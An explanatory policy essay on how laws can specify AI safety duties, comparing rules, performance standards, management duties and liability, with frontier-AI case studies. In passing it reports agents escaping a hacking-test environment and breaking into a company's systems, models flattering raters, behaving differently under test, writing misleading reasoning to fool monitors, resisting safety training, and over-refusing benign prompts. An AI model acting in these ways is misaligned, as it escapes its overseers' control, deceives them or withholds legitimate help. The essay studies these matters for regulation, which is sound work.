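# Prescriptive rules, performance standards and liability as ways of specifying AI safety

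## What a legal safety duty can specify

Safety regulation consists of binding commands that governments use to make hazardous activities less likely to hurt people. A legislature that wants safer pipelines can name the equipment operators must install, set a limit they must stay within, order them to assess and plan for their own risks, or let them choose their precautions and make them pay for any damage. Governments have used all four approaches in industries such as offshore drilling. They now face the same choice for artificial intelligence (AI), above all for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The approaches differ in who decides on the precautions, and therefore in who needs to understand the hazard.

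### The four-cell grid

People in regulated industries usually sort safety rules into "prescriptive" and "performance-based" ones. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, found that people use these labels so loosely that they obscure the choice between kinds of rule. For instance, rules that require a firm to run a safety management system are often called "performance-based", even though they don't require the firm to reach any particular level of performance. The committee's report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, instead sorts duties along two dimensions.

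A duty concerns means if it orders a firm to take or avoid an action, and ends if it orders the firm to reach or avoid an outcome. It is micro-level if it targets one contributor to the harm, and macro-level if it targets the ultimate problem. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the National Academies chapter that sets out these distinctions, illustrates micro and macro with cars. US regulators try to reduce crash injuries through hundreds of vehicle standards on lighting, braking and so on, each addressing one factor. For fuel economy, they set an average for a maker's whole fleet and leave weight and engine size to the maker. Unlike a fleet average, a catastrophe that has not happened cannot be measured, so for catastrophic risks a macro-ends duty has to be either a general duty to be safe or liability for the harm.

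| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Prescriptive rule (install this type of valve) | Performance standard (keep emissions below this level) |
| Macro | Management duty (write a safety plan and carry it out) | General duty or liability (keep the workplace free of recognised hazards; pay for spills) |

Pipeline regulation provides examples of three of the cells. Buried steel pipe corrodes from the outside, so both the US pipeline regulator (the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, or PHMSA) and its Canadian counterpart require operators to install cathodic protection, which generally means applying a low-voltage current to the pipe. This is a prescriptive rule, and it leaves the operator almost no choice. To write it, the regulators had to understand how the corrosion happens and be confident that the remedy works under a wide range of conditions and that every operator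 can use it. Checking compliance is easier, since an inspector only has to confirm that the equipment is there and working. The US offshore regulator carries out more than 20,000 inspections a year with about 125 inspectors because most of its rules can be turned into checklists.

Pipes can also split when the pressure inside gets too high. PHMSA addresses this risk with a performance standard, which sets a formula for the maximum safe operating pressure. The designer may trade off steel type, wall thickness and fabrication method to stay within it. The regulator can write this standard without knowing the best way to build a pipe, but it must know how pressure relates to rupture and where to set the limit, and it needs a measurement it can trust.

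How much freedom a firm has depends on how strict the limit is. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one tailpipe limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters, because nothing else available at the time would meet it. The National Academies committee pointed out that, in the short run, such a limit is as constraining as an order to fit the converter. But if someone later invents a better device, a firm can adopt it straight away under the limit, whereas under the order it would need a waiver or a change in the law.

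The chance that an excavator hits a pipeline depends on what lies along the route, and no regulator in Washington knows that for every mile. PHMSA therefore requires each operator to write its own damage-prevention programme, and the operator decides whether to add protective casing, send out patrols or run public awareness campaigns. The main attraction of such a management duty is that a regulator can draft it while knowing little about local risks. Checking compliance takes more work, because an inspector has to judge whether the plan is good and whether the operator follows it. Canada's regulator reported that, with its existing staff, a single audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

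That expense is easiest to justify where accidents come from several things going wrong together. Before 2010, US offshore drilling rules consisted largely of narrow commands aimed at individual risk factors. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April, killing 11 workers, investigators criticised the rules for missing risks from interactions between equipment and crews, and within about six months the government made safety management systems compulsory. Such a duty rests on a presumption that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely. Operators do not have to show that accidents have become rarer, and the committee conceded that the reduction in risk "may not be provable empirically".

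In the offshore industry, liability rules include the Oil Pollution Act and the Clean Water Act, which make operators pay for oil spills. The payment provisions contain no instructions about prevention, so firms choose their own precautions. The drafter has to define the event that triggers payment, decide whether to cap the damages, and choose between negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. Routine inspection is unnecessary because a catastrophe is hard to hide, but afterwards someone must put a figure on the harm and, in a negligence case, prove fault. Managers may also accept a small chance of ruinous losses if they expect insurance or bankruptcy to absorb them. The National Academies committee warned that liability may be unacceptable as the only form of control for catastrophic harms.

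The grid sorts duties but does not show which kind works best. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concluded that systematic research on that question was lacking and that claims about the merits of each type were "too often anecdotal". It advised considering the problem, the industry and the regulator's capacity, and expecting a mixture of types.

### One AI hazard, written four ways

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing and deploying a large AI model. Developers collect and filter a very large amount of data, pre-train a model on it for weeks or months, and then alternate between fine-tuning the model ("post-training") and testing it. They build the result into a usable system by adding parts such as content filters and web access, release it either through their own servers or as "open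 weights" that anyone can download, and continue to monitor and update it.

One hazard is that such a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule this out. Models have become more knowledgeable since. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological misuse risk, says that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology on which human experts average 21.6%. It is less certain whether such knowledge makes a novice competent in the laboratory. In a 2025 laboratory study, models gave novices no clear advantage. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, a fault that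 is less common in 2026 models. The 2025 result may therefore already be out of date.

A legislature worried about this could require developers to remove every document on certain listed topics before pre-training. This is technically possible, and an inspector with access to the dataset could confirm that the developer had done it, but the inspection would not show whether the model is dangerous. For the rule to protect anyone, its drafter must know which documents carry the dangerous knowledge, whether a model trained without them lacks the ability, and whether a finished system with web access could look the material up. The drafter also needs some idea of what useful knowledge the model would lose, since much of the same biology serves medical research.

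A performance standard would set a maximum failure rate on a specified test, and a candidate test exists. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists, some hazardous and some benign. If the law required a model to refuse 98% of the hazardous prompts, the developer could comply by filtering data, training the model to refuse, or adding a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers). In the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed, with a refusal rate of nearly 99%, and Grok 4.7 would have failed.

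Such a duty is hard to draft, however. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, well after release, so the law would have to specify when and how often to test a model. It would also have to specify which variant to test. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, while every variant with the full safeguards refused all of them. (OpenAI corrected the early variant after SecureBio reported the problem.) A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts, though it answered 56.7% a week later. The duty would also rest on the assumption that refusing these prompts predicts safety with real users, who can rephrase a request or break it into smaller steps.

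If the law said only "assess and manage this risk", the legislature would settle none of these questions itself. The developer would have to find out whether its model could give a novice meaningful help, write down what it would do about that, and do it. Recent US state laws on frontier developers lean towards this form, and the leading companies already had voluntary plans of this kind. One advantage is that a developer studying its own users may notice a danger the drafter did not have in mind. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked users who were scientists, not novices, and whose use of its models could have supported weapons work. This form also requires the regulator to be able to tell a serious assessment from one that is merely long.

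Under the remaining version, "pay if it happens", a developer would owe damages if someone used its model to build a weapon and hurt people with it. No one would need to specify a filter or a test in advance. But while an oil spill usually has an obvious source, the victims of an attack would have to show that the model's help made a difference, which is hard when much of the information is already on the internet. If the rule is negligence, the court must also decide what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this, but the developer still has to work out which precautions are worth their cost. The damage from an attack could also exceed what the company can pay.

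### Mixed duties, and four meanings of "standard"

Statutes usually mix different types of requirement. A single rule can require protective equipment (means) that has passed a test for fire and impact resistance (ends). PHMSA combines its damage-prevention programmes with a specific requirement that every operator use a "call before you dig" system. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, regulates the statistical properties of training data, and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk. Mixing them also suits the way developers work. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. A legislature could reasonably treat each layer differently.

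The word "standard" has four meanings in this field. Economists and legal theorists use it for an open-ended norm, such as "take reasonable care", that gets its content only when someone applies it. They contrast it with a precise rule, whose content is fixed beforehand. A performance standard is a duty to reach a testable result, as with pipeline pressure. A technical standard is a document, often from an industry or professional body, such as the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice on offshore safety management. It may contain methods, results or management steps, and it binds no one until a law or contract refers to it. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court treats as reasonable in a negligence case.

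All four can appear in one lawsuit. A court applying the open-ended norm of reasonable care has to decide the standard of care for AI developers, and it might look to a technical standard that contains a performance standard for refusals. A duty's place in the grid also doesn't determine how precise the duty is. "Avoid unsafe pressures" and "avoid pressures above X psi" are both micro-ends duties, so a drafter has to choose between them on other grounds, mostly economic.

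### What each design takes for granted

A prescriptive rule requires the regulator to know a method that works, and a performance standard requires a measure that tracks the harm. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI regulators are badly placed to supply either. Fixed rules require regulators to know exactly which actions and outcomes to demand, which is hard because the technology is varied and changes quickly. A uniform performance test is a poor fit for a model that people use for almost anything. Coglianese and Crum recommend management duties, partly because developers know more about their systems than officials do.

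That is a good argument about who knows more, but it leaves open whether anyone knows enough. Liability has the same weakness. Cary Coglianese, who sat on the National Academies committee, presented its report to US pipeline advisers in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019). The slides list among liability's drawbacks that it may give too little direction to firms that do not know what to do. A court in a negligence case has the same problem if there is no agreed precaution to compare the defendant's conduct with. Anthropic, the party with the best access to the facts in the biological case, has already met this limit. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards, its tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's own danger threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would.

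## Judging how much is known about a safety practice

Before drafting a duty for AI developers, a legislator has to ask whether enough is known about each practice it might cover to write that practice into law. Some practices are much better understood than others. Software companies have long experience of paying outsiders to report bugs, while tools for reading a model's internal computations are mostly still research. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for sorting practices by how much is known about them.

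### How specific, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues place each requirement on a spectrum from principles to rules. Principles are open-ended norms, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure". Rules are precise, such as an order to fine-tune models with a named method. The paper classifies individual requirements rather than whole laws because one clause of a statute may warrant exact wording when another does not.

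The drafter first works out how specific the wording of a requirement can usefully be. This means asking whether experts understand the risk, including the chain of events that leads to harm, and whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it. If either answer is no, a precise rule may be expensive and protect nobody. The drafter also asks how much firms need legal certainty, which usually favours precision, and how far their interests diverge from the public's. Divergent interests can favour either a principle or a precise rule, because a firm that would interpret a principle in its own favour may also look for loopholes in a rule.

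With that ceiling in place, the drafter decides who should fill in the detail: the legislature, the regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards. The choice depends on what each body knows, how slowly it makes changes, how often the requirement will need updating, whether the body's interests suit the purpose, and whether someone above it can supervise. A standards body may know more than a legislature, but if industry dominates it, the regulator may want to keep the details. When none of the three knows enough, the law should state the aim and leave developers to work out the details under the regulator's supervision.

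Schuett and colleagues tried this on nine practices from a policy paper that the UK government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policy (tying safeguards to levels of dangerous ability) | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which ability |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (probing a model for faults) | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Methods change fast, and developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
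| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what governments need, and firms have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls, including for model weights | Middle | Security agencies know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are new |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Bug-reporting practice carries over, but it is often unclear how to patch a model |
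| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have usable standards, though watermarks are still unreliable |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Little agreement on which research matters most |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Nobody fully understands what risks a dataset can pose |

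The practices that can be specified precisely mostly concern information: what a developer reports, how outsiders report flaws, and how people recognise AI output. The practices that bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous have to be specified more abstractly. However, a rule that is abstract about method can still be exact about results. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could set a required level of resistance to attacks and leave the technique open, which would be a performance standard.

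They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure of many of the exact positions. Overall, they advise starting with broad principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They expect the law to become more precise as best practices emerge.

### The seven assumptions since 2024

This advice rests on seven assumptions, labelled A to G. Schuett and colleagues accept that heavier use of rules might be better if some of these assumptions are false. They are worth checking because two years is a long time in this field.

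Assumption A is that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly. Events in cybersecurity support it. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment built to test their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

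Assumption B, that many safety practices are immature, is also mostly true. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the field still had not established best practices and that safeguards varied between developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what open-weight developers disclose about five kinds of safeguard and found little about most of them, including resistance to tampering. Firms may be doing more than they report, but a regulator can't base a rule on practices that nobody has described.

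The third assumption (C), that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, looks weaker than it did. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on removing dangerous training data, and its researchers worked at EleutherAI (a research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. But they used small models, and testing whether a technique works on frontier models still requires a company that can train one.

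On incentives (D), Schuett and colleagues assume that the market pushes developers to spend too little on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Two Chinese developers provide counterexamples. Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety testing with vetted partners, and Moonshot AI deliberately reduced a model's hacking ability. Both sacrifices were fairly small, so they do little to weaken the assumption.

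Assumption E, that regulators lack expertise and information, is now only half right. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the UK institute and its American counterpart of a Moonshot model whose weights were not yet public. The model scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 24%, and that the agencies found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Governments evidently have people who can do this work, although neither institute is a regulator. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers see little of how developers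 test their models or how well their safeguards perform.

The same episode gives some support to assumption F, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The agencies could see that the safeguards had failed without having to specify what would have worked. Certifying that a developer's safety plan is good enough is harder, and in early 2026 there were no standardised external audits of such plans.

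The last assumption (G) is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues infer this from the companies' wealth and small number, giving OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. This suggests that the companies have the resources to cope, but it doesn't show how they would behave under a vague duty. The inference is also weaker now that companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release models not far behind the leading ones.

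On balance, the case against premature technical rules still holds, but there is less reason to leave the details to developers alone, because public bodies can now run some of the tests and outside researchers can supply some of the techniques.

### Safety training and misuse filters

A drafter has to settle technique by technique whether a given behaviour reduces the risk. The most common technique is safety training, in which developers fine-tune a model on human ratings of its answers and then train it on examples of attacks so that it learns to refuse them. This reduces harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. In these figures, the success rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but was still fairly high. One public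 exercise gathered over 60,000 successful attacks of various kinds on leading models. Training on human approval may also teach models to flatter or deceive the people rating them.

The protection can also be shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. This weakness matters much more for a model that anyone can download and modify than for one that stays on its developer's servers. Most of the evidence comes from deliberate tests, so it is still unknown in both cases how often real users get past the training.

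A developer can also run filters on requests and answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates these as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get through. They also work only while the developer controls the system, because someone running a downloaded model can leave them out.

### Removing dangerous training data

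O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data keeps a model from learning it, which would leave nothing to suppress later. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without documents on biology that could help a weapons maker. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that a keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put some back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

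The filtered models scored far lower on a multiple-choice test of relevant but harmless biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

This is probably the strongest result for any technique discussed here, but it has limits. The models could still use dangerous information if a search tool supplied it. The test measures knowledge related to weapons work, not the ability to do it, and the models were tiny by current standards. Filtering may also make models less useful, since dropping whole documents can remove good material along with the bad, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out. The same paper says most frontier laboratories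 already do some basic filtering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

In October 2026 Moonshot provided a test at a much larger scale. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that while developing the successor, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although no one had set out to train that ability. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. For the open-weight release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

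Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on its own set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

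Removing the cyberattack data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model would otherwise have scored about 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only a sixth. If a law had required developers to remove such data, Moonshot could have complied and still released a model that solved more than twice as many of these hacking tasks as its predecessor.

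At least two things could explain why the effect was so much smaller than in the biology experiment. Exploiting software draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas specialised biology is easier to separate from everything else a model learns. Moonshot also intervened late, on a model built on the same base as Kimi K3, while O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. The published figures can't show which reason matters more.

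Moonshot aimed only to keep a freely downloadable model from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders cannot check that ranking because the test is the company's own. Even so, a with-and-without comparison from a large developer is rare, and a regulator could reasonably ask other developers for the same.

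### Interpretability, reasoning monitors and weight security

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. In one proof of concept, interpretability tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic began using them to study whether its models were aware of their situation, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that production systems had made little use of interpretability, and that it was not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. Experts disagree considerably about its promise. No one has quantified how much harm it prevents, so a duty to use it would for now amount to a duty to do research.

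Reasoning monitors check the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A person or another program looks through those steps for signs of deception or harmful plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, but not a dependable one. If developers train a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, it can learn to write misleading reasoning. Drafters should be careful with any duty to show clean reasoning, because it could encourage that training and so spoil the evidence the monitor needs.

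Protecting model weights is a different kind of problem, because the danger is a thief who takes the model and strips out its safeguards. Developers can use ordinary cybersecurity, such as tight limits on who has access. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but a theft may go unnoticed and the most capable attackers may not have tried. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI data centres might not withstand those attackers. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Governments also hold classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack, so this is the one technique here where the state may know more than the developer. Securing the weights offers no protection once a developer publishes them.

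The table below sorts the six techniques for a drafter. "Measure" here means only that a test can produce a number, which may or may not track safety.

| Practice | Evidence that it works | Can anyone measure the outcome? | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Reduces harmful answers; weak against hostile retraining | Partly, through refusal rates and attack tests | Developers, with outside testers on its failures |
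| Misuse filters | Very effective against misuse, though some attacks get through | Partly; misuse that the filter misses may stay hidden | Developers, who run the filters and see the traffic |
| Removing dangerous training data | Strong for biology in small models (O'Brien and colleagues); partial for hacking in a very large one (Moonshot) | Yes for a specific ability, if someone also trains an unfiltered version | Outside researchers for small models, developers for large ones |
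| Interpretability | Proof of concept; little use in production | Not yet in terms of harm prevented | Developers and academic researchers |
| Monitoring of model reasoning | Helps to find flaws; can be unreliable | Partly, where testers already know what the monitor should catch | Developers |
| Security of model weights | No confirmed public theft by December 2025; doubtful against the best attackers | Poorly, since a theft may go unnoticed | Security agencies on attackers, developers on their own systems |

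## Choosing between a precise rule and an open-ended norm

A legislature that wants developers to protect their models' weights could order them to take "reasonable care" against theft, or it could list the access controls and encryption they must use. Schuett and colleagues would choose between these wordings mainly based on how much experts know about security. Economists add that working out what the law should require costs money, so the better wording also depends partly on how many people will use the answer.

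### Paying once or paying every time

Much of the later work on this question starts from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), where "standards" means open-ended norms. If the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, a court only has to find out how fast the driver went. If the law instead requires a reasonable speed, the court must also decide what speed was reasonable.

Any law against driving too fast requires someone to work out what speed is too fast. The lawmaker does this once when writing a precise rule, such as a speed limit. Under an open-ended norm, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, each driver has to guess what a court would decide, and the court has to work it out again for each driver who comes before it. A precise rule therefore usually takes more work to write but less to learn and apply.

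The lawmaker bears the cost of writing a law once, however many people it governs, while the other two costs recur, so precise rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar. Millions of drivers use the same kinds of road, and it is far less wasteful to study stopping distances once, when writing the rule, than to have each driver commission a study. But if a situation comes up once a decade and looks different each time, a legislature that tries to provide for every variant will work out many answers that nobody uses.

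Kaplow's second argument is that when people can easily work out what a law requires, more of them do so, and their conduct comes closer to what the lawmaker wanted. Under an open-ended norm, some will pay for advice and others will guess, sometimes wrongly.

An open-ended norm gradually becomes more like a precise rule if courts decide enough cases under it. Once a court has ruled that omitting a certain precaution was unreasonable, the next firm has definite guidance.

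### A break-even example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a precise rule on releasing models costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million per decision to learn and apply. An open-ended norm costs $1 million to write and $0.5 million per decision. The rule costs $9 million more to write and saves $0.4 million per decision, so the two break even at 9 ÷ 0.4 = 22.5 decisions.

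If five developers each make four releases a year, they make 20 decisions. In the first year, the norm costs 1 + (20 × 0.5) = $11 million and the rule costs 10 + (20 × 0.1) = $12 million, so the norm is $1 million cheaper.

After that, which option is cheaper depends on how long the rule lasts. If the legislature did not have to change the rule for three years, the rule would cost $16 million in total and the norm $31 million. If AI changed so fast that the legislature had to rewrite the rule from scratch every year, the rule would cost $36 million over the same period, and the norm's cost advantage would grow from $1 million to $5 million. Partial revisions could keep the rule cheaper than the norm over three years, but only if each of the two revisions cost less than $7.5 million.

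A sixth developer would reverse the first-year result by bringing the number of decisions to 24. Larger losses from wrong decisions can also reverse it. Suppose developers misread the norm and decide wrongly 10% of the time, compared with 5% under the rule, and each wrong decision costs the public $10 million. Over 20 decisions, this adds $20 million to the cost of the norm and $10 million to the cost of the rule.

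| Invented case | Precise rule | Open-ended norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decisions in one year | $12m | $11m |
| 24 decisions in one year | $12.4m | $13m |
| 20 decisions a year for three years, rule left alone | $16m | $31m |
| The same, with the rule rewritten every year | $36m | $31m |
| 20 decisions, $10m per mistake, 5% mistakes under the rule and 10% under the norm | $22m | $31m |
| The same, with 15% mistakes under the rule | $42m | $31m |

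In the last row, the rule is badly written, so developers who follow it often do the wrong thing. Higher stakes strengthen the case for whichever wording leads to fewer mistakes, even if it is less precise. For AI, it is hard to estimate which wording that is.

The $10 million writing cost is at least plausible. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that a standards board proposed in an earlier version of a Californian bill on children's chatbots would have cost the state between $7.5 million and $15 million a year.

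### When a precise rule fits badly

Concern about badly fitting rules goes back at least to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). A precise rule is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it permits harmful conduct. Most precise rules are both, because drafters cannot foresee every case and have to describe a complicated purpose in a few words. Ehrlich and Posner treated this misfit as a drawback to weigh against the savings that precision brings elsewhere.

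*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) built on their work and split precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its readers agree on what its words mean. It is accessible if they can apply it without much effort. It is congruent if following it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the aim is for pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The US aviation regulator used a flat age limit of 60. That rule is easy to understand, but it grounds many pilots who are still safe and may keep a few who are not. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" is short and seems closer to the aim, but people will disagree about whom it covers. A set of tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure, flying hours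 and other factors might be objective and accurate, but it would be cumbersome to use.

Fixing one of these wordings tends to bring back the faults of the others. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, the rule becomes vague again. If it exempts those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the test is clear but has little to do with flying. Processing a stream of exemption requests may also use up much of what the simple rule saved.

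Kaplow (2012) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that such comparisons confuse how much detail a law contains with when it gets that detail. The age limit fits badly because it considers only one fact about a pilot. The tables consider many facts, and the regulator fixes them in advance too. A court that applied "unreasonable risk" by looking only at a pilot's age would do no better than the age limit. So the complaint that precise rules are over-inclusive is often a complaint that they are too simple. This seems right, but it helps people drafting AI rules only if someone knows what to put in the tables.

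AI law already has thresholds similar to the age limit. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25. A developer can calculate whether a model exceeds either threshold. When the 10^26 figure was first proposed in 2023, that much computation cost roughly $100 million, so companies that reached the threshold could also afford to comply.

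O'Keefe and Frazier describe how thresholds based on training computation have become less suited to their purpose. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover smaller companies, which is why California's vetoed SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million. Reasoning models have also weakened the link between training computation and ability. Some recent proposals instead use a company's overall spending on AI research or computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

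### Precision and the choice between means and ends

A duty can be exact or vague whether it specifies an outcome, such as avoiding unsafe pipeline pressures, or the means of achieving one. Four ways of protecting model weights illustrate the combinations.

| | Precise | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Encrypt stored weights with a listed algorithm | Use suitable security measures |
| Ends | Keep a certified team of attackers from copying the weights during a 30-day exercise | Keep the weights reasonably safe from theft |

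A drafter who confuses how precise a rule is with whether it prescribes a technique may choose the wrong remedy. For example, a drafter worried that encryption methods will go out of date may ask for a duty of reasonable care, when requiring a precise result, such as surviving the 30-day exercise, would also let developers change their methods. An open-ended duty can still tie developers to one approach. A duty to "make appropriate use of interpretability tools" is vague, but it would require even developers who think those tools are useless to use them.

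Management duties vary in the same way. A law could require developers to assess a model "when appropriate", or it could require an assessment within the 30 days before release and another after every update that changes the model's weights. The second version specifies when developers must assess the model but not what the assessment must cover.

### Frontier developers and the number of decisions

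Several features of frontier AI favour open-ended norms. There are few developers, so a precise rule would apply to few decisions, which makes the effort of writing it harder to justify. Their systems also vary, so each release may raise different questions, and most parts of a rule may be used only once. Because the technology changes fast, lawmakers would have to rewrite the rule often or let it fit worse each year. The companies can also afford good lawyers, so they can probably cope with some legal uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assume.

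Diver's comparison of licences with prohibitions supports the same conclusion. Lawmakers tend to write less precise criteria for granting a licence than for forbidding an act. A licensing decision requires a prediction about something large and complicated, such as the effect of a new bank on its market, and a prediction based on simple criteria is likely to be wrong. Deciding whether to release a frontier model requires a similar prediction, even where no law requires a licence.

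But the number of decisions could change. If a law required a fresh judgement for every monthly update, the five developers in the invented example would make 60 decisions a year, and the precise rule would cost $16 million, compared with $31 million for the norm. The number of developers could also rise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that many more companies will probably produce frontier models if ever-larger training runs stop being the main source of progress.

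A law can also be more precise in some parts than in others. Diver expects clear wording for offences that are easy to hide, such as moving hazardous chemicals unsafely, because vague wording makes evasion more tempting and harder to prove. A developer could quite easily hide a theft of model weights or a dangerous test result. There is therefore a good case for precisely wording a duty to report either within a fixed number of days, especially since the same questions (what to report, to whom and how soon) come up at every company.

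Lawmakers usually leave penalty provisions looser, and Diver's analysis suggests they are right to. The same breach may deserve a small fine at one company and a large one at another, and only a few officials apply these provisions, after someone has already found a violation. An AI statute could reasonably have an exact reporting deadline, a loosely worded duty of care over releases and a wide range of fines.

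### The case for precision

The most practical argument for precise rules is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that a developer missed a reporting deadline. Proving that the developer took unreasonable risks with a release could take years of expert testimony, and the regulator would be arguing against people who know the system much better, so a small agency may decide not to try.

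Well-paid lawyers can tell a company what a norm probably requires, but they can also find a reading of "reasonable" that allows next week's release. The developer knows what a precaution would cost and the regulator doesn't, so the developer can claim that almost any precaution is too expensive. A precise rule removes that argument, but a developer can avoid a rule based on a computing threshold by training a model to just under it. Pilots can't avoid an age limit of sixty in this way because they can't change their age.

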